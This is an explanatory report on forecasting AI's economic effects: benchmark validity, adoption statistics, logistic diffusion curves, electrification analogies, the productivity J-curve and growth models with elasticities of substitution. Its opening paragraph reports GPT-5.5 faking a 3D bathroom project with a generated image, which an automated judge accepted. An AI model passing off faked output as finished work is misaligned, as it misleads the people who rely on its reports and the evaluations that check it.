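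AI also had trouble judging the results. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D, but it used an image generator to fake a picture of the room. Spotting this required opening and inspecting the 3D file, which takes some of the skills the AI worker lacked. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, has a milder version of this problem. Its automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

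Such tests leave out many of the tasks expected to be automated last. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect AI with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI can do a whole profession. For example, a freelance animator starts with a complete brief, but an employee may have to work out that the company needs a different video, persuade the marketing director and remember the argument for the next campaign.

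### How far are benchmarks from jobs?

Narayanan and Kapoor say AI benchmarks have poor "construct validity", meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. In the joint article in Asterisk, they and the *AI 2027* team agree that AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would make the underlying work easy to automate. An AI could resolve the bug reports in a coding test better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

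Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen accept that the gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness is important, but think it is smaller. They regard some benchmarks, including RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. METR takes most of its time-horizon tasks from those two, so the dispute affects how much weight to give METR's trend.

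If the gap stays a fixed multiple, it won't delay automation for long. Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI amounts to about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower one. If the gap keeps widening, as he believes, the delay will be longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection goes further. They think building AI that can do virtually everything people can will require feedback from the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. If they are right, progress on existing tests is little help in predicting when the remaining tasks will be automated.

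METR's finding that AI designed no useful tests fits their view for now. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index also started close to zero, and it rose about sixfold in less than a year. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will become reliable at everyday tasks such as booking flights, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will take much longer.

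## How fast is AI spreading, and what sets the pace?

In early October 2026, 24.6% of American firms used AI in some part of their business, up from 17.3% eleven months earlier, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a health-care consultancy. Some forecasters think AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, while others expect a slow change over decades. They disagree partly about what to count, because access to AI has grown much faster than the amount of work people do with it.

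### The case that diffusion is already fast

Edelman argued in Epoch AI's podcast that the obstacles that usually slow the spread of a new technology hardly apply to AI. People already use ChatGPT on their phones, so OpenAI can add a feature to the app and advertise it to all of them the next day. She expected new capabilities to be widely used within a year or two of release, and perhaps within months.

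She did think it was a real problem that people try AI on a task, watch it fail, and don't check again when a better model comes out. She proposed that OpenAI have ChatGPT review what each user has been doing and tell them when it can do something new for them. One of the speakers, probably Sevilla, added that a firm without the software to connect AI to its own systems can ask AI to write that software.

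Competition puts pressure on firms that are slow to adopt AI. If two translation agencies produce equally good work, but one uses AI and charges a quarter as much, customers who can't tell the difference will choose that one. Edelman also expected some companies to buy firms whose staff were already leaving the work to AI, and then cut the payroll. An industry can therefore change even if most of its managers would prefer to wait. She thought the serious delays would come from building data centres and training models.

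This argument is strongest where customers can compare results and switch providers easily. It is weaker for a hospital, which can't win patients by offering cheap diagnoses that no doctor has checked.

### The case that organisations set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call this "deployment" and use "diffusion" for what people then do with the capability, how often and for how long. Their example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released the first one, fewer than 1% of users used a thinking model on any given day.

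The same example also gives Edelman some support. Users had ignored the better thinking models for a year. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose a model for each question automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that this dramatically raised the use of thinking models. But OpenAI could remove this obstacle only because it controlled the product, and it can't rewrite a hospital's rules in the same way.

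*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the path from research to social change into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, some people adopt the products early, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, companies need time to find out how their products fail, and users have to learn what the products are good for. The last stage is the hardest to predict because it often needs many people to agree. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

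Safety can slow the earlier stages too. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's reading of their original essay, contrasts the game-playing program AlphaZero with Waymo's driverless cars. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, so it could learn as fast as its computers could run. Waymo has to learn on real roads, but it can't put many cars there until it has shown that they are safe, and with few cars it gathers experience slowly.

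Even quick adoption may not bring large gains. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside limits keep the slow parts slow. In law, they expect competition to cancel some of the gains, because if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many pages, each has more to read and neither gains an advantage.

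Their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They say that how impressive a new model is shouldn't affect whether anyone believes the forecast. Evidence against it would have to come from what organisations do with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology's effects can arrive gradually at first even if it is unlike earlier technologies. That is a fair criticism of treating today's slow adoption as proof of their view, but it gives no reason to expect adoption to speed up.

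### What the adoption figures count

Narayanan and Kapoor consider it meaningless to compare ChatGPT's two-month rise to 100 million users with the much slower growth of other services, as a popular chart does. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until other people join, and Spotify initially required an invitation. Two months is also too short to show anything except curiosity. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT took another year to reach 200 million users. Growth later sped up again, and Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

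User numbers don't show how much work has changed, so economists have tried to measure AI use at work directly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from late 2025: one of firms by the Census Bureau, one of individuals by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, and one of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The table adds the latest Census figure and an estimate of working hours that Narayanan cites.

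| What the figure counts | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use it for their job every day | 12% | November 2025 |
| Firms that use AI for anything | 18% | December 2025 |
| Firms that use AI for anything | 24.6% | Early October 2026 |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | 2024 |

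The first and fourth rows can both be roughly right because a small share of firms employs most workers. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Fewer than 1% have 250 or more, but those firms employ 56% of workers and are the most likely to use AI. In an average of the latest six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

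Firm size explains only part of the difference. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighting firms by number of employees raises the rate from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Allen suggests that people answering the Census survey may leave out minor uses. Senior executives may also feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

The wording of a survey question can affect the measured adoption rate as much as real changes in firms' use of AI. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about any business function, and the rate in manufacturing rose from about 5% to 12%. Most of that jump came from the new question, so a chart that joined the old and new answers would exaggerate how quickly manufacturers adopted AI. Under the new wording, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least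 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a national rate between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, so much of the rise to 24.6% is recent.

### How much work people do with it

Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey gives the best measure of how heavily workers use generative AI. In the year to November 2025, the number of workers using it at all grew by 31%, and the number using it every day grew by 32%. The share of users who use it daily therefore stayed at about 29%.

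Executives don't use AI much either. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

A similar gap appears among small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had been through the bank's training programme. The share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. These owners are probably keener on AI than most, since the Census Bureau finds much lower use among small firms. But the survey shows AI spreading to more serious work. Among owners who use AI, the share using it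 for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42% in two years.

A cautious, heavily regulated industry such as health care can adopt AI quickly without changing much. Use among American health-care and social-assistance businesses rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied, and is now above the national average. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that doctors who say they use AI may mean that it types up their dictated notes. In American Medical Association surveys, 11% of doctors in 2023 and 12% in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

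Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of firms using it. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, while the share of firms using AI rose by about 40% over eleven months. Some of that money comes from consumers, but some customers must also be using AI much more heavily than before. This heavier use is probably in programming, and AI already writes most of the new code at Anthropic. Allen thinks heavy use in a few areas such as software engineering might be enough to justify AI companies' investment. The depth of use is therefore very uneven, and AI has already changed some jobs even though average use is 1.5 hours a week.

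Few firms see any effect on output yet. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, less than half a percent a year. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 93% of owners who used AI said it had helped their business, but 84% said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce. Owners can find AI helpful because it saves them an hour on a marketing email, even if it doesn't increase sales.

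### The argument over "AI 2040"

In July 2026 AI Futures published "AI 2040", which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the proposal, governments would slow AI research, make AI companies reveal more about their work and spread power among more companies and countries. The year in the title is not a forecast, and Kokotajlo calls the scenario's "Plan A" a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him.

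AI Futures paid a consultant to criticise drafts of its scenario and asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside it. One was that the scenario relied too readily on a sudden jump in AI's power. He argued that AI's test scores had improved enormously over the past decade, but that its effects on the world, apart from AI companies' revenue, had been underwhelming. People shown today's scores ten or twenty years ago would probably have imagined great scientific breakthroughs or the loss of most office jobs. He therefore thought that anyone who expects the next jump in scores to transform the world should explain why the last one didn't.

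The consultant offered several possible explanations. AI may rely on memorised examples more than people do, so it looks more adaptable in tests than it is. Slow steps elsewhere in a business may hold up the ones that AI speeds up. Or large numbers of capable AI systems may fail to build on one another's work, as he thinks brilliant psychologists have often failed to do.

Kokotajlo replied that since 2021 he had been predicting AI's effects on society as well as its abilities, and that he had overestimated some effects and underestimated others. He had overestimated how much people would use AI for persuasion. But AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and AI had added more to economic growth than he expected. He also said that AI companies' use of AI in their own research was a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

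His record is a good answer to the charge that he ignores effects outside the laboratory. The revenue figures are less convincing, because they measure what customers pay rather than what they gain. His point about research is harder to dismiss. AI companies can adopt AI unusually easily, since most of their work is software and their staff are enthusiastic, so their experience is a poor guide to hospitals or banks. But if AI can speed up AI research enough, models will keep improving even while hospitals and banks adopt them slowly. Slow adoption would then delay progress mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

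### Extending the adoption curve

New technologies often spread along an S-curve. Adoption is slow while few people know about the technology, speeds up as it becomes familiar, and slows again when only the reluctant are left. The standard version is the logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*p* is the share of firms that have adopted by year *t*, *t*₀ is the year when half have adopted, and *r* sets the speed of adoption. The log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rises by *r* every year, so the shares from two different years are enough to draw the whole curve.

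Suppose firm use rises from 18% to 22% in eight months, close to what Census surveys showed between the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026. The log-odds rise by 0.25, from ln(18/82) = −1.52 to ln(22/78) = −1.27, in two-thirds of a year, so *r* is about 0.38. The log-odds are zero at 50%, so at this rate the remaining 1.27 would take about 3.4 years, and half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2029. Reaching 90%, where the log-odds are 2.20, would take nearly six more years, until late 2035.

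The table repeats the calculation with newer Census figures and with Bick, Blandin and Deming's data on workers.

| Measure | Rise | *r* | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, to summer 2026 | 18% to 22% in 8 months | 0.38 | End of 2029 | Late 2035 |
| Firms using AI, to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% in 10½ months | 0.50 | End of 2028 | Spring 2033 |
| Workers using it at all | 31% to 41% in a year | 0.42 | Autumn 2026 | End of 2031 |
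| Workers using it daily | 9% to 12% in a year | 0.31 | Spring 2032 | Mid-2039 |

The projected date for 90% of firms to be using AI moved by more than two years when a few more months of data were added, so these dates are not precise. If the two readings in the second row were each off by half a percentage point in opposite directions, the date for half of firms could fall anywhere between the summer of 2028 and the spring of 2029.

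The curve also assumes that *r* never changes. So far it has been fairly steady. Under the older, narrower Census question, use rose from about 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025, which gives an *r* of 0.56. Models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but firms didn't start adopting them noticeably faster. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better models alone don't speed up diffusion, although the change of question makes the comparison rough. The evidence also covers only models that help with parts of a job, and firms would have a much stronger reason to adopt a model that could replace a whole department.

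A third assumption is that every firm will eventually adopt AI. Many American firms are tiny, and a one-person plumbing business may never need it. The two latest readings fit a curve that levels off at 50% of firms just as well as one that keeps rising to 100%. The first curve would reach 35% at the end of 2027 and the second 38%, so it will take years of data to tell them apart. The difference matters less for the economy than it seems, because the firms least likely to adopt AI employ few people.

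Firms have recently predicted their own short-term use of AI accurately, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison reported by TechInformed. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% did. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to rise by more than a quarter in six months and it rose by only 14%. Their recent accuracy makes a sudden surge or collapse over the next few months unlikely, but firms can't report plans for systems that don't exist yet.

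Most importantly, these adoption figures don't measure how heavily people and firms use AI. A firm that asks a chatbot one question every two weeks counts the same as one that has handed its accounting over to AI, and even daily use can mean just one email a day.

### Why electric motors took decades

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David used the electrification of factories to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand near the shafts, and many had to run whenever the engine did.

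When factories first electrified, they replaced the steam engine with one giant electric motor, according to an article by the technology publisher O'Reilly that applies David's argument to AI. They kept the shafts and belts, so the work hardly changed. The large gains came later from "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. According to *AI's three stage revolution*, unit drive also allowed larger, lighter and airier buildings, finer control of each machine, and new equipment such as portable power tools.

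An owner had to redesign or replace the factory to get those benefits, and it made little sense to scrap a steam engine that still worked. Engineers and managers also had to learn to plan the new layouts. David reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

Other technologies have had similar delays. Tractors freed about three acres of cropland for each horse they replaced, because farmers no longer had to grow its feed. Yet only 4% of American farms had a tractor by 1920, according to Arena Magazine's *the diffusion dilemma*, which says mechanised farming eventually raised American GDP by 8%.

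The broadest evidence comes from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. In 2010 they reported that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that even powerful technologies can take decades to affect the whole economy. Economists surveyed for that paper gave delays in adoption as one reason they expected economic growth to stay near its past trend. The 45-year average isn't a good forecast for AI in the United States, because it includes many poor countries that adopted technologies long after rich ones did, and because AI chatbots have already reached most countries.

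The logistic curves for AI and electric motors measure different things, so they are a poor guide to which spread faster. Electric motors went from 5% to half in two decades, which gives an *r* of about 0.15, less than a third of the latest figure for firms using AI. David's figure for motors is a share of all the power in factories, so a factory with one small motor would hardly have affected it. The closest figure for AI is the share of working hours in which people used it. That was between 0.5% and 3.5% in 2024, below the level that electric motors had reached in 1899.

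A bank's call centre can make the same mistake as the first electrified factories if it adds AI without reorganising the work. If AI only suggests replies for an agent to read out, the agent may save a few seconds on each call. To save most of the cost, the bank would have to let AI look up the account, decide on the refund and pay it. That requires new rules about who can authorise payments and someone to handle the cases that go wrong.

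### The productivity J-curve

Because of the way statisticians measure investment, a technology can make productivity appear to fall before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

Suppose an insurance firm has 100 employees who each process ten claims a week, for a total of 1,000. It buys an AI system and assigns ten employees to clean up old records, test the system and train their colleagues. The other 90 process 900 claims a week. The firm still pays 100 people, so measured productivity falls 10%, from ten claims per employee to nine.

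The ten employees' work has given the firm usable records, trained staff and a better way of handling claims. National statistics count some software as investment, but they generally leave out training and reorganisation. They therefore include all the labour as a cost but omit much of what it produced.

Two years later the new process works, and all 100 employees are back on claims. With AI they handle 1,300 a week, so measured productivity has risen by 44% from its low point and by 30% from where it started. The statistics now overstate the improvement, because part of the output comes from an earlier investment that nobody counted. Across the economy, measured productivity is too low while many firms are reorganising at the same time and too high after they finish.

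The J-curve explains how a useful technology can have no visible benefit at first, but flat productivity isn't evidence that large gains are coming, because a useless technology would also leave productivity flat. Signs that firms are making the hidden investment would be better evidence. Executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week, and owners who have mostly not integrated it into their operations, don't seem to have started much of that investment. If so, many firms have yet to enter the J-curve, and the temporary drop in productivity may still be ahead.

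### Does software sold by subscription avoid these delays?

A subscription removes some of the reasons electrification was slow, but not all of them.

| Cause of delay | Electric motors | AI sold by subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Buying equipment | Large cost, so owners waited for old engines to wear out | Small monthly fee, easy to cancel |
| Getting improvements | New motors | New models arrive automatically |
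| Learning | Engineers and managers | Nearly every user, again whenever AI changes |
| Redesigning the work | New layouts and buildings | New procedures, records and responsibilities |
| Permission | Mostly the owner's decision | Often regulators, insurers and clients too |

The first two rows help explain why breadth has grown so fast, and may also help explain why depth hasn't. An owner who had paid for a new factory had a strong reason to make full use of it, while a manager can try AI for a small fee, use it for emails and change nothing else.

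AI's ability to help install itself matters most in the third and fourth rows. In 2025 AI couldn't do the whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI was sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work. But redesigning a claims department is largely cognitive work. If AI could do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, it could also map the old process, write the new software, clean up the records and prepare the training. This is an important difference from electric motors, which couldn't redesign a factory.

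AI could do that work quickly, but it couldn't shorten the waiting. The bank described earlier had a contract with an outside firm until 2029 and wanted to watch complaints for a year before sending AI more calls. Suppose a four-year delay is half work and half waiting. If AI does the work ten times as fast, the delay falls to 2.2 years. If only a quarter of the four years is waiting, it falls to 1.3 years. AI would spread most slowly in industries where most of the delay is spent waiting for a safety trial, a court case or a change in the law.

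New firms could avoid some of this, because they have no old contracts or staff to move. A new bank built around AI could start with automated calls on its first day. It would still need a licence and have to persuade people to move their accounts.

The two camps agree more about how AI will spread than their public dispute suggests. In their joint article in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* all expect industries to hand tasks to AI fairly gradually until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if firms were using such AI within the next decade, it would not be spreading like a normal technology. In late 2025 the three from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it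 soon.

If full cognitive automation arrives in 2035, as Edelman expects, most large firms would have time to reorganise before 2040 if delays lasted one to three years, but not if they lasted as long as those of electrification. The speed would then depend partly on what people decide. For example, a legislature could require a human doctor to approve every diagnosis even after AI had become better at diagnosis than doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on AI should stay outside its control, and they describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction.

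## How much would automating cognitive work speed up economic growth?

On Epoch AI's podcast, Sevilla said that automating remote tasks over a decade might bring economic growth of up to 10% a year, but not 30%. He based this forecast on the institute's estimate that such tasks take up about 30% of American working time.

He also gave a rule of thumb that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. The rule doesn't support his figure of 10%. Automating 30% of tasks over ten years means 3% a year, which would raise growth from 2% to about 5%. To reach 10%, AI would have to automate 8% of tasks a year, and at that rate it would run out of remote tasks in less than four years. Edelman was less sure of the rule. She put the share of tasks AI could automate in 2025 at somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, a range far too wide to test the rule.

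### How far can automated work replace the rest?

If AI makes 30% of tasks 1,000 times more productive while people do the other 70% as before, the effect on output depends on whether the additional cognitive work can replace other work. A thousand times as many architectural drawings won't produce more houses if the number of builders stays the same. But a factory with very good planning software might need fewer people to move stock around.

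Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, introduced earlier for researchers and computing power. Here, σ is the percentage by which firms increase their use of automated work, relative to other work, when its relative price falls by 1%. As automated work gets cheaper, its share of total spending falls if σ is below 1, stays the same if σ is 1, and rises if σ is above 1.

If the automated tasks start with 30% of total spending and become *m* times as productive, output is multiplied by:

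*Y* = (0.7 + 0.3 × *m*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *m*^0.3. The table sets *m* at 1,000 and spreads the gain over ten years.

| σ | Output (start = 1) | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 3.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 8% |
| 1 | 7.9 | 23% |
| 2 | 104 | 59% |

At a σ of 0.5, output can never exceed 1.43 times its original level (1 ÷ 0.7), even if AI becomes a million times more productive. At a σ of 1, output has no ceiling, and each tenfold gain in AI's productivity doubles it. Sevilla didn't mention an elasticity, but his 10% matches a σ of about 0.7 if ordinary growth of 2% continues alongside the gains from AI.

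The ceiling limits the total gain but not the growth rate in any one year. If AI took over the full 30% of tasks in three years instead of ten, output could grow by almost 13% a year with a σ of 0.5, but only for those three years. Sevilla could therefore be right about 10% growth in 2035 even if the boom ended before 2040.

The example also leaves out what happens to the people whose tasks AI takes over. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output at a σ of 0.5 would roughly double instead of rising by 43%. That would add about 7% a year over the decade.

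### Which elasticity is realistic?

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that σ is high. He used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the job tasks in a US government database and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. He assumed that half of the displaced workers would find other work. With a σ of 0.5, which he considers pessimistic, the economy would double. With a σ of 10, it would grow more than tenfold. If that took a decade, growth would average more than 25% a year.

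Barnett's main evidence is the Covid pandemic. About a third of American workers began working from home, but output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. This is weak evidence about whether one kind of work can substitute for another, such as whether cheap accounting can make up for a shortage of plumbers, because most of those people were doing the same tasks in a different place. Barnett accepts that the share of tasks that can be done remotely may be higher than people thought, but says AI would then have more work to automate, so the gains would still be large.

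He also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, where a higher value means they replace each other more easily. Most estimates were between 1 and 3, and correcting for journals' preference for certain results raised the likely value to about 4. But these estimates may not apply to AI, because skilled workers can do many unskilled jobs if they have to, while an AI without a body can't do physical work such as stocking shelves.

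Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at only 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which almost always find an elasticity below 1. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be even lower, because those estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

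The history of computers supports them. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing power became so cheap that spending on it didn't keep up with the rest of the economy, as expected if σ is below 1. This doesn't always happen. In Barnett's example, the British textile industry became more important to the economy as machines made cloth cheaper.

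The elasticity between cognitive and physical work seems more likely to be below 1 over a few years, when firms have little time to redesign what they do. But no one has measured it for AI that can do whole jobs, and the result rises from 1.43-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 to almost eightfold at 1.

### From small gains to explosive growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the percentage it saves on that work. For example, saving 14% on 5% of the economy's work cuts total costs by 0.7%, or 0.07% a year for ten years. According to Karger and colleagues, his estimate is this low because he thinks most tasks exposed to AI have low value or can't yet be automated reliably.

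This kind of estimate depends heavily on the assumptions about AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) used Acemoglu's framework but allowed models to keep improving, and estimated that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year. In the paper's experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8%.

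The experiment also gives some reasons for caution. AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software, although participants had only a simple chatbot. Newer models did better work on their own, but people using them didn't hand in better work than people using older ones.

Jones and Tonetti allow AI to go much further. They call tasks "weak links" because output depends most on whichever essential tasks improve slowest. With their elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, unlimited productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by just under a fifth. Unlimited productivity in 95% of the economy would multiply output by only 3.6, though output would have no ceiling if machines did the last 5% as well.

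Their model also uses machines to find new ideas, which improve the machines and lead to more automation. If automation continues at the pace of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

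That faster version starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate, so its dates are probably too early even if its assumptions are right. The numbers are also preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call "heroic". The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, a figure apparently taken from a different draft. The blogger himself expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he expects automation to happen sooner.

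Explosive growth is easier if machines can do all essential work. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000 and earns its owner $50,000 a year after repairs and running costs. If owners spend $30,000 of that for each machine on building more, the number of machine workers grows 30% a year, and output can grow with it. If better designs then halve the price, growth doubles to 60%. The human workforce can't grow this way because owners can't use their profits to make more people.

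In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour, according to Karger and colleagues. Their reasons for not giving higher odds include regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling AI.

The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates research as well as production. More output then pays for more research, which makes workers and machines more productive and raises output again. In some of these models, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

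Full automation doesn't have to cause endless acceleration, though. In a model by Restrepo (2025), computers can do all economically valuable work, and output eventually grows in line with computing power, so the economy would grow quickly only for as long as computing power did.

| Model | Work AI or machines take over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | A small share of tasks | 0.07 points a year |
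| Merali | Similar tasks, with improving models | About 1.8% a year for a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pace | More and more tasks, slowly | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | More and more tasks, quickly | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most human labour | About a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
| Models reviewed by Trammell and Korinek | Production and research | Growth can keep accelerating |

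These results differ mainly because the models differ in how much essential work they leave to people, and for how long. The elasticity determines how much that remaining work holds back growth, but a low elasticity alone doesn't rule out explosive growth. Epoch AI's model, *GATE*, has a default σ of about 0.6 and can still produce it, because AI eventually does every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the two groups' disagreement largely to bottlenecks in production.

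*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models the automation of cognitive tasks alone, using a σ of 0.5. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. Output in 2030 is still only 32% higher than it would have been without AI. The paper gives no probability for this scenario, but it shows that growth could briefly reach Sevilla's 10% even if physical work remains a bottleneck.

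### How fast could companies build robots?

Sevilla and Edelman said the speed of economic growth after 2035 would depend on how quickly companies can build robots, how much adding researchers would achieve, and how much increasing intelligence would achieve.

Sevilla thought the software to control robots would be ready before there were enough robots. In 2025, one of the speakers estimated that a humanoid robot cost between $100,000 and $1 million and was still worse than a person at physical work. At a 5% rate, a $1 million robot costs its owner $50,000 a year in interest alone, more than three times what a full-time worker earns at the US federal minimum wage. At $100,000, the interest is only $5,000 a year, and a robot that worked as well as a person could easily be worth buying.

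Edelman imagined companies spending $100 billion on robots, then $1 trillion, then $10 trillion. At $100,000 each, $10 trillion would buy 100 million robots. If each worked 6,000 hours a year, together they would work as many hours as 300 million full-time workers. But the scenario allows for billions of robots by 2038, and even one billion at that price would cost $100 trillion, almost a year of world output. The price would have to fall to about $10,000 each for $10 trillion to buy one billion robots.

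The world makes more than 60 million cars a year, or about 90 million vehicles including trucks and buses. One speaker mistakenly put the number of cars at about 100,000 to show how hard it would be to build robots in large numbers. Making 100,000 robots a year would be a tiny industry next to carmaking, and making 100 million would mean producing only slightly more robots than the world now produces vehicles.

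The world can therefore make complicated machines in the numbers Edelman had in mind, but carmakers took about a century to reach that scale. She thought three years would be enough to go from the first 10,000 robots to around 100 million, but under her own rule for AI infrastructure, such a ten-thousandfold expansion takes ten years. Robots could shorten that by building other robots, and she thought this might start to help once there were just 100,000 of them.

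She also suggested that people could do some of the work before robots were ready. A worker with little training could point a phone at a broken machine, and AI would show them what to do and check each step. Sevilla thought this might raise robot production by about 50% but not much more, because factories would still have the same number of machines.

### More researchers, and cleverer ones

Edelman thought AI could quickly increase the cognitive labour available for research a thousandfold. She first suggested this might bring a decade of progress in a year. When Sevilla objected, she said some fields might move that fast but the average might be closer to three years of progress in one. Sevilla thought the economy of a world moving three times as fast would grow by about 6–10% a year.

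Jones and Tonetti's equation for new ideas, which has the same form as the earlier one for software progress, gives a way to check these numbers:

growth rate of *Q* = *q* × *R* × *Q*^(−3)

*Q* is the stock of useful ideas, *R* is the amount spent on research and *q* is a constant. Each time *Q* doubles, the same percentage improvement needs eight times as much research. In the calibration, the stock of ideas starts out growing about 1% a year. Making three years of progress in one year would then take about three times the normal research effort, and making ten years of progress would take about twelve times.

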